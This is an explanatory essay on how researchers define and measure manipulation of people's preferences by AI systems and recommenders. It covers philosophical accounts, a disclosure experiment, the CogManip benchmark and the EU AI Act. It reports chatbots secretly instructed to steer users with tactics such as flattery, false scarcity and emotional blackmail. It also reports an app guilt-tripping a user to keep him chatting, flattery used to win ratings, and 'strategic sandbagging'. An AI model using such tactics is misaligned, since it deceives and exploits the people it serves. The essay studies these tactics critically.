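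Requiring consent beforehand catches changes that a system imposes on someone who then comes to like them, as with Bob. It also distinguishes his case from Diana's. She refuses the nudge when she is tired, but if she signed up for the trainer the day before, she agreed to the change in advance, whereas Bob never agreed to anything similar.

Asking people afterwards whether they approve of a change catches changes they wanted but regret, as with Derek. Here too, the answer can depend on when they are asked. The man who logged on for five minutes, an example adapted from Pettigrew, wants to keep scrolling while he is online but, once he has logged off, wishes he had stopped. A pop-up survey in the app would record approval, but an email survey the next morning would not. Researchers should also ask whether people are glad the system changed them, not only whether they like the result, because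 Pettigrew notes that someone can be pleased with a choice and still object to having been nudged into it.

Questioning an unexposed group detects a system that changes people's meta-preferences before asking for their consent. The woman who now wants to care about status sincerely approves both times, but similar women who never used the feed would turn the offer down. They are the only people in the test whom the system has had no chance to influence, but what most of them would accept may not suit the woman herself.

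The test can reject good changes. A child who hates maths may refuse to be made to enjoy it, and people who have never cared for opera may see no point in learning to love it. A refusal is therefore a reason to examine the change more closely. It carries less weight when the user is a child, because parents and teachers often have to consent on the child's behalf.

A test based on the user's acceptance can also allow bad changes. Suppose an assistant persuades people to want expensive laptops partly by exploiting a common but false belief that cheap ones break within a year. Its users might agree to the change beforehand and approve of it afterwards, and people who never used the assistant but share the belief might approve as well.

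## Did the influence bypass the user's own judgement?

The laptop customers' approval is sincere but rests on a bad reason. Under autonomy-based definitions, a preference change is manipulative if it came about through influence that bypassed or weakened the person's own judgement.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Philosophers disagree about what it means to bypass someone's judgement. Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

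In the literal sense, an influence bypasses reason if it works without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. This definition excludes guilt trips, which work only because the person thinks about them. A looser definition counts every non-rational influence, but it would mean that a candidate who dresses smartly for an interview is manipulating the employer, because one good suit is little evidence of how she works. The philosopher Joseph Raz applies the idea directly to preferences, holding that manipulation does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". A researcher would still need to know which ways of forming a preference count as perverted.

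On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a desire that falls short of some ideal. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he makes Othello jealous without cause. Many people would also call it manipulative when a teenager nags his parents until they buy him a phone, but the account doesn't cover this case because the parents need not believe or feel anything faulty. The account is also harder to apply to preferences than to beliefs, because researchers can check whether a belief is false but have no comparable check for a new taste for luxury watches.

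Supporters of the trickery account disagree about whether the manipulator must regard the reason or emotion as faulty, or whether it must be faulty by an objective standard. The objective standard suits software better because it doesn't require finding out what a language model regards as a faulty reason.

On the pressure account, a manipulator makes refusing worse for someone without going as far as coercion. A doctor might make clear that he will be upset if a patient turns down a drug, and the patient might take it to keep the peace. Iago is a counterexample, because he manipulates Othello by misleading him, without threatening him. Most philosophers who defend this account claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate people.

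Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum developed an influential version of the bypassing account with digital technology in mind. They define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. A shopping feed that predicted when a user buys on impulse, and showed offers only at those times, would fit well. Peer pressure doesn't fit, because a teenager whose friends are pushing him to smoke knows what they are doing and why.

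One response is to count either trickery or pressure as manipulation. This covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle suggests that both work by causing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen argues instead that manipulation has no sharp boundary, and that cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. If he is right, a test should score how manipulative an influence is rather than classify it as manipulative or not.

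Bypassing someone's judgement can also serve their autonomy. In one of Noggle's examples, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. An app that tricked a gambler into keeping his own resolution would be similar.

### Definitions for language models

Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, combine the three families. Under their definition, a system's communication is manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the system, and if the response results from at least one of the following:

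- the system bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- the person adopted a faulty mental state;
- the person was under pressure, facing a cost from the system for not doing what it said.

"Benefit" can mean higher reward or lower loss on the system's training objective. The definition doesn't require intent, which Kenton and colleagues consider hard to ascribe to AI systems.

Suppose a company trains a companion app to prolong conversations. A user types goodbye, the app replies that it will be lonely, and he stays out of guilt. The definition counts this as manipulation because he registered the message, his response raises the app's reward, and his guilt is misplaced. Now suppose a different app, trained only to answer factual questions correctly, produces the same line because it learned from novels in its training data. His staying doesn't benefit this app, so the definition classes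 the line as an error, even though it affects him in the same way. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues object that the training objective alone isn't enough to judge whether a system benefits.

Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad. It can cover a sad story, a joke that depends on a brief false belief, and graphic warnings about smoking. They accept this because they would rather know about every such case, even if some benefit the person. A definition this broad is reasonable for a monitoring tool, which only has to select conversations for someone to check, but it would be a poor basis for a ban.

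In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues proposed another framework, which Akbulut and colleagues adopt. It describes manipulation as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy. Rational persuasion, by contrast, has open aims and succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. Because manipulation must be deliberate under this framework, identifying it requires establishing intent, a problem Kenton and colleagues had avoided.

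To test the condition about scrutiny, researchers could give people the same message with either sound or faulty evidence. If both versions persuaded equally well, something other than the evidence changed people's minds. This experiment would check whether the person responds to good reasons, whereas the test for carelessness checks whether the system does.

### How much can a user reach?

Some researchers have tried to express a user's autonomy as a number. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, studied recommenders that learn from ratings. As *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) restates their definition, an item i is reachable for a user u if she could change her rating history in some way that would make the system recommend i. Her reachability can then be expressed as a share:

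number of reachable items ÷ number of items available.

Their recommender predicts her rating of an item as

r̂_ui = p_u · q_i + b_i + c_u + μ,

where p_u is a list of numbers describing her tastes, q_i is a matching list describing the item, and the other terms adjust for popular items, generous raters and the overall average.

Suppose a woman has rated one gardening video, described by (1, 0), and one politics video, described by (0, 1). In the simplest case the adjustments are zero, and the system treats her two ratings as her tastes. It has three new videos to offer: one on gardening, one on politics, and one on a political dispute over allotments, described by (0.5, 0.5).

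| Her ratings of the old gardening and politics videos | Predicted: gardening | Predicted: politics | Predicted: allotments | Top recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Gardening |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Politics |
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Three-way tie |

The prediction for the allotment video is always the average of the other two, so that video can tie with them but never rank above both. If the system shows only the top video, she can reach two of the three videos, or 67%. If it shows the top two, she can reach all three. If she had rated only the gardening video, on a scale from 1 to 5, a typical system would set her unknown taste for politics to zero. Gardening would then come top whatever rating she gave, and her reachability would fall to 33%.

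Dean, Rich and Recht also attach a cost to reaching an item. The cost is higher when the ratings a user would have to give are further from those the system predicts she would give.

Reachability is a property of the recommender that researchers can calculate without observing anyone's preferences, so it can't show whether preferences have changed. A feed could turn almost all its users towards politics while leaving every gardening video reachable. A user may also not know which ratings to change to reach a video, or may have to give a low rating to one she loved. For a chat assistant, the share of reachable outputs would be close to 100% and of little use, because a user can get almost any harmless text by asking for it.

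### Control over the future, and belief beyond the evidence

Empowerment is a broader measure of a person's control over what happens next. Kanwal and Tran note that researchers often formalise it as the mutual information between actions and outcomes, which is how much one could learn about the outcome from knowing the action. In the standard version, a person's empowerment is

max over p(a) of Σ p(a) p(s′|a) log₂[p(s′|a) / p(s′)],

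where a is an action, s′ is the state that follows, and the sum runs over all actions and states. The maximum is over every way of choosing among the actions.

If an app has four settings and each reliably produces a different feed, the user's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the four settings produce only two different feeds, it is 1 bit. If the app ignores the settings, it is 0 bits.

Because the formula takes the maximum over all ways of choosing, the choices a person actually makes don't affect the result. If the app made her like politics so much that she always picked the same setting, her empowerment would still be 2 bits. Kanwal and Tran therefore argue that researchers should also consider the person's beliefs and preferences, not just the outside world. A craving she could no longer get rid of would then count as a loss of control. But researchers would need to predict how each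 of her possible actions would change what she wants, which is harder than observing what she wants now.

Empowerment also doesn't account for the value of the options. Giving a gambler a thousand slightly different betting games increases his empowerment, and installing software that blocks those games reduces it, even if he asked for the software.

A measure based on beliefs would compare how far someone's belief moved with how far the evidence justified moving it. Bayes' rule gives the justified belief in a hypothesis H after evidence E:

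b* = P(E|H) P(H) / P(E).

If the person ends up with belief b₁, the unwarranted part is b₁ − b*.

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that a cheap laptop will fail within a year. A sales assistant shows him a bad review that is twice as likely to appear if the laptop will fail than if it won't. His odds should go from 1:9 to 2:9, which is about 18%. If he ends up at 50%, his estimate is about 32 percentage points higher than the review justifies.

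This differs from Kanwal and Tran's rule that a system should not increase people's factual errors. If the laptop later fails, the customer's move from 10% to 50% will have reduced his squared error from 0.81 to 0.25. The assistant would then have satisfied the rule, even though it frightened him into an estimate well above what the review supported.

Calculating b* requires agreement on the starting belief and the strength of each piece of evidence, which is realistic for a laptop's failure rate but not for most political arguments. b* also depends on how the assistant chose the evidence. If the assistant searched through hundreds of reviews for the worst one, that review justifies hardly any change in belief. The measure is also zero when a preference changes without any change in belief, so it can detect manipulation that works through beliefs but not the change in preference itself.

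### Does the effect survive disclosure?

If an influence works only because it is hidden, telling people about its aim and method should weaken it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 488 people in the United States. Each person chose a topic they were unsure about and asked a chatbot for advice. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer people towards a harmful conclusion, such as choosing risky investments if they asked about managing money. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery and false scarcity.

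About half the participants saw an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic, and clicking a label showed the exact words, how they might influence the reader and what hidden aim they might serve.

Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved towards the chatbot's goal by an average of 15.3 points without disclosure and 3.3 points with it. After adjusting for topic, the estimated difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). Disclosure also made people less willing to act on the advice, but it reduced their trust in the chatbot's intentions by more. Even with the labels on screen, people didn't push back in about 40% of their messages, and they challenged the chatbot's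 motives in fewer than 5%.

This is good evidence that disclosure protects people from this chatbot, but weaker evidence that the chatbot's influence depended on being hidden, because a warning might make people discount any advice, including sound advice. To test for that, researchers would need two more groups who talked to an honest chatbot, one with similar warnings and one without. If warnings reduced the honest chatbot's influence by 5 points, only about 7 of the 12 points would be specific to manipulation.

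The disclosures began during the conversation, so they may have stopped beliefs from changing rather than reversed a change. Smith and colleagues revealed the hidden aim to everyone at the end, but then asked them to rate only the advice again, not the original statement. To learn whether a change survives disclosure, researchers would have to measure it again after revealing the aim. They would also have to measure preferences, since this study measured only beliefs.

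Even a well-designed disclosure test would detect only hidden manipulation. Nagging and guilt trips can work on people who recognise them, so their effects would persist after disclosure and the test would miss them. The test can also flag harmless influence, such as a magic trick that loses its effect when explained.

### Scoring conversations for tactics

Another approach is to look for manipulative tactics in what the system writes. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,000 situations, such as choosing a financial product or seeking comfort after bad news. It tested 13 language models as the assistant, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT-4o played the user. After four rounds of conversation, GPT-4o also scored the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, including fabrication, false urgency, flattery and emotional blackmail, for a total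 out of 150.

The four models that averaged above 30 were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4 scored lower, though its general capability is about the same. Yue and colleagues take this as a sign that training can separate capability from manipulation.

These scores don't show how often the models manipulate people in ordinary use. The researchers gave every assistant a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and told it not to mention the goal. They also told the judge that even one extra empathetic sentence could count as manipulation and that it should not "give 0 lightly". The judge could also read the assistant's private reasoning, which an outside auditor usually can't.

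To check the judge, 14 trained people scored 1,680 of the conversations, with two people scoring each one. They used the scale very differently. Some gave totals anywhere from 0 to 120, while the judge's totals were mostly between 20 and 40. After the researchers adjusted for each person's scoring habits, the correlation between human and AI scores was 0.459. Yue and colleagues call this strong evidence of consistency. The correlation is clearly above chance, but the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human scores. The adjustment also removes differences in overall level, so the comparison can't show whether people would agree that a total of 30 is high.

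Smith and colleagues had even less success with automatic labelling. Two of them labelled the tactics in 100 chatbot replies, and their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. They gave up on the classifier and took the labels for their experiment from the chatbot's own plan, which only researchers who control the chatbot can do.

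Yue and colleagues also report that higher manipulation scores went with lower resistance in the simulated user (a correlation of −0.89). But the same judge gave both scores in the same answer, so rating a conversation as manipulative could easily have led it to rate the user as less resistant.

In a further test, Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. Its scores for emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence fell, but its scores for "strategic sandbagging" (pretending to be neutral) rose. They suggest that the rise may reflect cautious wording rather than harmful manipulation. If so, the benchmark sometimes penalises an assistant for being neutral as instructed.

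Tactic scores measure the process of influence rather than its outcome, and a simulated user has no preferences to change. Researchers therefore have to study people to learn whether the tactics work. Akbulut and colleagues did this by pairing counts of manipulative cues with results from human participants.

### The EU's legal definition

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act turns several of these ideas into law. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, its ban on manipulation applies only if all of several conditions hold, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The table applies the conditions to an invented case, in which a betting company's chatbot hides its purpose and, over several months, gives a man a taste for gambling.

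| Condition | The betting chatbot |
|---|---|
| Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU | Met |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably met, because it hides its purpose |
| The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Disputable, because he may know the odds perfectly well |
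| The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken | Met if he would not have opened an account without it |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Met if he loses his savings, but not if he bets a little each month |

The law therefore combines an autonomy condition with a baseline and a requirement of harm. It doesn't specify which baseline to use, so the company could argue that he would have started gambling through a rival's app. Despite the word "purposefully", the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A separate part of Article 5 bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only where significant harm results or is likely.

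If the man had acquired the taste but not yet placed a bet, the law would have no decision to consider. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) argued that a system could cause harmful behaviour much later by distorting someone's preferences now, and proposed that the draft ban cover the material distortion of preferences as well as behaviour. The final text still refers only to behaviour.

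Their proposal would close the gap, but a regulator would then have to distinguish a distorted preference from one that had merely changed. Their definition of an informed decision is little help here because it is circular. It requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence and the absence of manipulation, but the law identifies manipulation partly by its effect on informed decisions.

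*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, proposed that the law also count lost time and lost autonomy as harms. Counting lost time would extend the law to feeds that keep people scrolling for hours. Counting lost autonomy would cover much more, because on most autonomy-based definitions all successful manipulation reduces autonomy. The harm requirement would then exclude only cases where the loss was too small to be significant.

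## Do the definitions agree on the same cases?

The EU's ban applies only if all its conditions hold at once, so it matters how often such conditions coincide. Six invented cases show where the five kinds of definition diverge:

- Maths tutor: A pupil asks a program to help her enjoy maths. Training rewards the program when pupils' interest rises, and it explains why it sets each puzzle. She comes to enjoy maths and is glad.
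- Random feed: An app shows uploads at random, and its users come to like whatever they happen to see.
- Clickbait: A recommender earns reward only for the next click. It serves misleading headlines, and its readers gradually lose interest in news, which they regret.
- Long-run feed: A feed earns reward for engagement over a whole year. Its users come to care about fewer topics, which makes them easier to serve, and they are happy with the result.
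- Hidden sales goal: A camera shop's assistant earns an undisclosed commission on expensive models. It uses only true arguments to interest a customer in wildlife photography, because people who take that up buy better cameras. He is pleased.
- Flattery: A company retrains its assistant on users' ratings. The assistant overpraises a man's business plan, and he comes to value running a business over having a steady job. His enthusiasm leads him to rate later conversations more highly, and he approves of the change.

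The answers in the table depend on three assumptions: the baseline is what happens if the user does not use the system, the question is whether the system gains from or intends the change in preference itself, and users say only after the change whether they accept it. A "yes" counts against the system.

| Case | Counterfactual: do preferences depart from the baseline? | Incentive: does the system gain from the change? | Intent: does it act for the sake of the change? | Endorsement: does the user reject the change? | Autonomy: does the influence bypass judgement? |
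|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths tutor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Random feed | Yes | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Clickbait | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Long-run feed | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Disputed |
| Hidden sales goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Flattery | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |

The five definitions don't all agree on any case. The incentive and intent definitions classify the tutor, but not clickbait, as manipulative, while the endorsement and autonomy definitions do the opposite. Users reject the change only in the clickbait case, even though the recommender gains nothing from it. The incentive and endorsement definitions could easily disagree about real systems too, because a system that profits from users' later satisfaction has a reason to produce changes they will approve of.

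### What causes each disagreement

The tutoring program has an incentive to change the pupil, but the change is what she asked for. The definitions disagree about this case because only some of them take into account what she wanted and how the program went about changing her.

The random feed changes users' preferences as a side effect of repeated exposure. Seeing something often is not a reason to like it, so this influence counts as bypassing judgement if every non-rational influence does. It does not count on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, because nobody is targeting a weakness in the users.

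In the clickbait case, readers lose interest after the click that earned the reward, so no causal path leads from their loss of interest to the reward. But the loss reliably accompanies the behaviour that training favours. Farquhar and colleagues call such effects "incentivized side-effects", and give the example of content that interests someone most and also happens to radicalise them. The "No" for clickbait would become "Yes" under the DR-MDP paper's broader definition of incentive, which requires only that every optimal policy changes the user.

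For the long-run feed, it is hard to tell whether a change in users' tastes is a means or a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues treat influence as intentional whenever the system has an incentive to cause it. Here that can count too much influence as intentional, because an accurate feed can narrow people's tastes by showing them what they already like. Suppose users would follow 10 topics without the feed, 9 with a random feed, 7 with an accurate feed that gains nothing from changing them, and 5 with the long-run feed. The incentive would then account for only two of the five lost topics. These figures are invented, but they follow the same order as the drift in the paper's simulation.

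The sales assistant gives good reasons but hides its aim. Under the definitions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is arguably manipulation, because the customer isn't fully aware of the influence, and also rational persuasion, because honest arguments lead him to endorse his new beliefs. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by AI, lists upselling among the intentions that a system can hide behind an offer to help. The commission seems less important than what the assistant leaves out. If it knows that the customer's old camera is good enough for wildlife but doesn't tell him, its true arguments mislead him.

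The endorsement and autonomy definitions lead to opposite conclusions in the flattery case because the man's approval depends on the praise that misled him. It is unclear whether the case meets the intent definition. Praise can earn a good rating immediately, so the assistant might flatter him just as much if his new ambition had no effect on later ratings.

### Choices that reverse a verdict

A random feed has no influence when the baseline is also a random feed. The sales assistant may have none either, if the baseline is an adviser without a commission who would have made the same arguments. Comparing the assistant with that adviser tests whether the commission made a difference, but not whether the customer would have taken up wildlife photography without any advice.

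The answers depend just as much on when a person's endorsement is assessed. Users of the long-run feed might have refused beforehand to have their interests narrowed, which would change that "No" to a "Yes". The flattered man might withdraw his approval once he learns that the assistant praises every plan.

In the clickbait example, the result also depends on what researchers ask the reader. In the DR-MDP paper's version, Carroll and colleagues find that a system serving the reader's initial preferences always shows clickbait, while one serving the reader's final preferences always shows real news. The reader who still trusts the feed rates clickbait more highly. But that reader could want to click on every headline and still refuse to become disillusioned, so researchers need to ask about that change as well as the headlines.

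The incentive verdict depends on training details that a product description may omit. For example, the long-run feed might still have an incentive to change users even if it were rewarded for predicted clicks. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which proposes a way to work out causal diagrams of AI systems, points out that companies commonly train click predictors on past users' data, so a change in how people react to content would also change the predictions.

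A verdict can also depend on the user. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the news recommender polarised partisan users but not centrists. It used the same strategy on types of user that were absent from its training, such as one with a 50% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 5% chance of clicking on anything else. Under their definition, the program as a whole counts as tampering because it exploits its influence in at least one situation, but an audit that recruited only centrists would miss this.

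### Which conditions imply which?

The random feed shows that influence doesn't require an incentive. An incentive doesn't guarantee influence either, and poor training is only one reason. Suppose a feed earns clicks from a football fan and would lose them if it made him tired of football. It has an instrumental control incentive over his interest, because its reward depends on how it affects that interest. Its best policy may be to leave the interest as it would have been under the baseline, and in that case even a perfectly trained feed would not influence him. The DR-MDP paper's broader definition rules this case out.

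Both definitions require that influence be possible. Carroll and colleagues note in their 2023 paper on manipulation that a system will probably have no incentive to change people if its outputs barely affect them. A more persuasive model could therefore acquire this incentive even if its developer left the reward unchanged.

The definitions may disagree when someone endorses influence that bypasses their reason. Suppose a man asks an app to make him like vegetables by briefly flashing pictures of them beside things he enjoys, and he is delighted when it works. Carroll and colleagues would probably call this persuasion, because he knew about the influence and agreed to it. It would count as manipulation under a definition based strictly on bypassing reason, because the pictures gave him no reason to change his tastes.

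Conversely, a person may not endorse a change in her preferences even when the influence didn't bypass her judgement. For example, a woman might read an accurate report about pig farming, lose her taste for bacon and wish she had never read it.

The definitions also disagree about attempted manipulation that changes nothing. Suppose an assistant invents a deadline to make a customer want a luxury watch, and she ignores it. Definitions that require a departure from a baseline, or a change that the person would reject, don't cover the attempt. The definition by Kenton and colleagues doesn't cover it either, because it requires a response that benefits the system. But the attempt counts as manipulation on the account that Akbulut and colleagues use, which concerns the process of influence. It also counts on the trickery view as *Interpersonal Manipulation* presents it, where manipulation is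 an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be norms of belief, desire or emotion. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects that view, although it grants that the view explains many standard cases.

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, but *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* argues that neither category contains the other. If that is right, a test for lying would miss some manipulation and detect some lies that aren't manipulative.

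### One definition or several measures?

The main argument for a single definition is that someone eventually has to decide whether to allow a system, and a company that can choose among five measures can publish the one on which it does best. The long-run feed's owner would report that users approve, and the clickbait site's owner would report that its recommender has no incentive to change anyone. Carroll and colleagues also cite Cass Sunstein's observation that rules against manipulation are spread across many areas of law, which makes a consistent legal account difficult.

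Philosophers disagree about whether a single definition is possible. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) argues that one account can explain both trickery and pressure. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a book chapter reviewing earlier attempts, raises the suspicion that no definition will capture manipulation. Ordinary examples support this suspicion. The tactics listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include nagging someone, making her doubt her own judgement, and directing her attention to something she fears, and it is hard to find a feature they share that legitimate influence lacks.

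Setting a minimum number of the five conditions doesn't produce a workable definition. Requiring all five would cover none of the six cases, and requiring at least one would cover all six. Requiring at least three would put the maths tutor in the same category as clickbait and flattery.

A more selective definition could require both a changed preference and bypassed judgement. It would cover clickbait and flattery and exclude the tutor, which seems about right. But it would still leave three cases in dispute and exclude every failed attempt. Researchers would also have to decide whether the man who asked for help to like vegetables was a victim of manipulation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* would separate whether he was manipulated from whether the influence was wrong. The first depends on how far the influence is hidden, exploits vulnerabilities and targets the individual. The second depends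 on other facts, for instance whether the influence serves someone else's interests rather than the user's.

Separate measures help engineers choose a remedy, because different problems need different remedies and a single score for manipulation would hide the difference between them. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to protecting a computer file. Making people type the file's name before deleting it prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker, whereas requiring a secret password helps with both. Similarly, removing the incentive to change users would help with the long-run feed but not with the random feed, where there is no such incentive.

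Separate measures are easier to justify in research than in law, where a single definition can be narrow and suited to its purpose. Even then, lawmakers can reasonably choose different definitions. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. A regulator could still use separate measures if it decided in advance which results would justify which action. For example, it could require a redesign wherever a company's training rewards changes that users would have refused beforehand, and prohibit misleading sales tactics whether or not they work.

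## How can a changed preference be told apart from a changed choice?

Most of these definitions apply only if a person's preferences have changed, but platforms record what people click, watch and type. Suppose a company gives a woman a new feed and she starts watching twice as many political videos. She may care more about politics now, or only her options, beliefs or habits may have changed. The new feed may also put political videos where she notices them, or it may be better at finding ones she would always have liked.

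### Options, attention and information

Economists have the same problem when they don't know which options a buyer considered. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) points out that the available options can then determine the choice entirely, so economists can't infer anything about preferences from it. For example, a man whose feed contains only football will watch football or nothing, whatever he prefers.

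The usual solution is to find something that changes which options people notice without changing what they want. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) gives advertising as an example, and *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) describes a study of computer sales that made this assumption. It is a poor assumption for research on preference manipulation because it rules out in advance the possibility being tested, that promoting something makes people want it more.

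In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of attention and information in an experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not show them. For each of more than 1,000 users, they randomly divided the 750 films that the software ranked highest into three groups. The site could recommend films from only the first group. It asked users how good they expected films from the second group to be, which drew attention to those films without recommending them. It did neither for the third group, the control.

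Over six months, users watched 1.2% of the control films, about 1.4% of the films they were only asked about, and about 3.0% of the films the site could recommend. Drawing attention to a film therefore explains little of the increase. When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. Users may therefore have watched more of the recommended films because they learned which ones suited their existing tastes. Their tastes may also have changed, but the study can't establish this because it measured what users expected of particular films, not what they value in films generally.

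### One shift in clicks, two explanations

Researchers often represent taste and visibility with a logit model, a version of the Boltzmann rule. The probability that a person chooses item j is

Pr(j) = exp(v_j + b_j) / [1 + Σ_k exp(v_k + b_k)],

where v_j is the person's taste for the item and b_j is the boost it gets from being recommended. The sum runs over all the items, and the 1 stands for choosing none of them.

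Suppose a feed offers a woman one gardening video and one political video. At first, her taste for each video and the feed's boost to each are zero, so she chooses each video a third of the time and neither the remaining third. Under a new feed, she chooses the political video half the time. Three explanations fit this change equally well.

| Explanation | Taste for politics | Boost for politics | Political choices in the feed | Political choices with no boost |
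|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old feed | 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% |
| New feed, taste changed | 0.69 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| New feed, visibility changed | 0 | 0.69 | 50% | 33% |
| New feed, half of each | 0.35 | 0.35 | 50% | 41% |

Her clicks depend only on the sum of her taste and the boost, so more data from the same feed would not separate the two. Researchers need to either vary the boost independently of her taste or offer her the videos without it.

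### How Netflix separates taste from visibility

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) varied the boost independently in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. They fitted a logit model to 35 days of viewing by about two million US Netflix users, who could choose from roughly 7,000 titles. The model gives each title a taste score for each user, plus boosts for appearing in different parts of the home page.

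Netflix recommends titles to people who will probably like them, but its software also varies some recommendations at random to learn. Researchers compared users whom the software classed as similar but who received different recommendations, and attributed the remaining difference in viewing to the recommendations.

The researchers checked the model with a separate five-week experiment on eight groups of about a million users each. In each group's recommendations, Netflix replaced randomly selected titles with titles from one category, such as unscripted shows. The researchers then measured how much of the viewing lost by the replaced titles moved to other titles and how much left Netflix altogether. The model's predictions correlated with the results at 0.86 and explained 73% of the variation.

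Zielnicki and colleagues also used the model to explain why people who receive a recommendation for a title are more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't. They attribute 51.3% of the gap to the recipients' greater interest beforehand, 6.8% to the effect a recommendation would have on anyone, and 41.9% to its larger effect on the people Netflix targets. The last figure depends heavily on the logit formula, because the model gives a title the same boost for every user. A boost that triples the odds of watching raises a 1% chance to about 3%, but a 10% chance to 25%.

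The experiment is good evidence that the model predicts how viewing responds to visibility, but much weaker evidence about preference shifts, because the model calculates each user's taste from what they have already watched. If a recommendation leads a man to watch his first baking contest, his estimated taste changes the next day. He may have acquired an interest in baking or revealed one he already had. Zielnicki and colleagues say they are more interested in how tastes develop than in separating these two possibilities. Their model can therefore estimate how much today's recommendations affect viewing, but not how far past recommendations produced today's tastes.

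### When the recommender is what changed

A feed can also prolong a change in someone's behaviour by learning about them. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms in which 28 celebrities recorded messages telling viewers to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. It stopped doing so for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed, so the campaign directly changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user gets each day.

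The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after it ended, the group still used the app 3.6% more at night, but the effect on total use had faded.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender new information about its users. Before it, the software showed some people few celebrity videos, so it collected little evidence that they liked them. The reminders produced new reactions, and the software adjusted later feeds in response. On this account, the users' tastes never changed, and the platform became better at satisfying them.

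To test this, they split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that the user plays.

In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in users' feeds was 3.9% higher than in the comparison group, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. Categories that tended to appear alongside celebrity videos gained more. This is good evidence that the feeds changed. But the celebrity category itself gained only 0.6%, which is surprising if the software had learned that people wanted more celebrities.

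Users also played a larger share of what the platform recommended in almost every category. This increase was not clearly related to how close a category was to celebrity content, so Luo and colleagues doubt that the videos worked as celebrity advertising. They attribute the increase to better choices of videos within each category, but a greater appetite for short videos in general would produce much the same result. The campaign had no detectable effect on live-stream viewing, which suggests that users had not become more attached to the whole platform, though Luo and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule this out. They also report larger changes in the feeds of users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

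The study therefore gives a plausible explanation of how behaviour could stay changed while preferences remain the same. It doesn't show whether this happened, because the researchers didn't measure preferences separately from behaviour.

### Measuring preferences outside the feed

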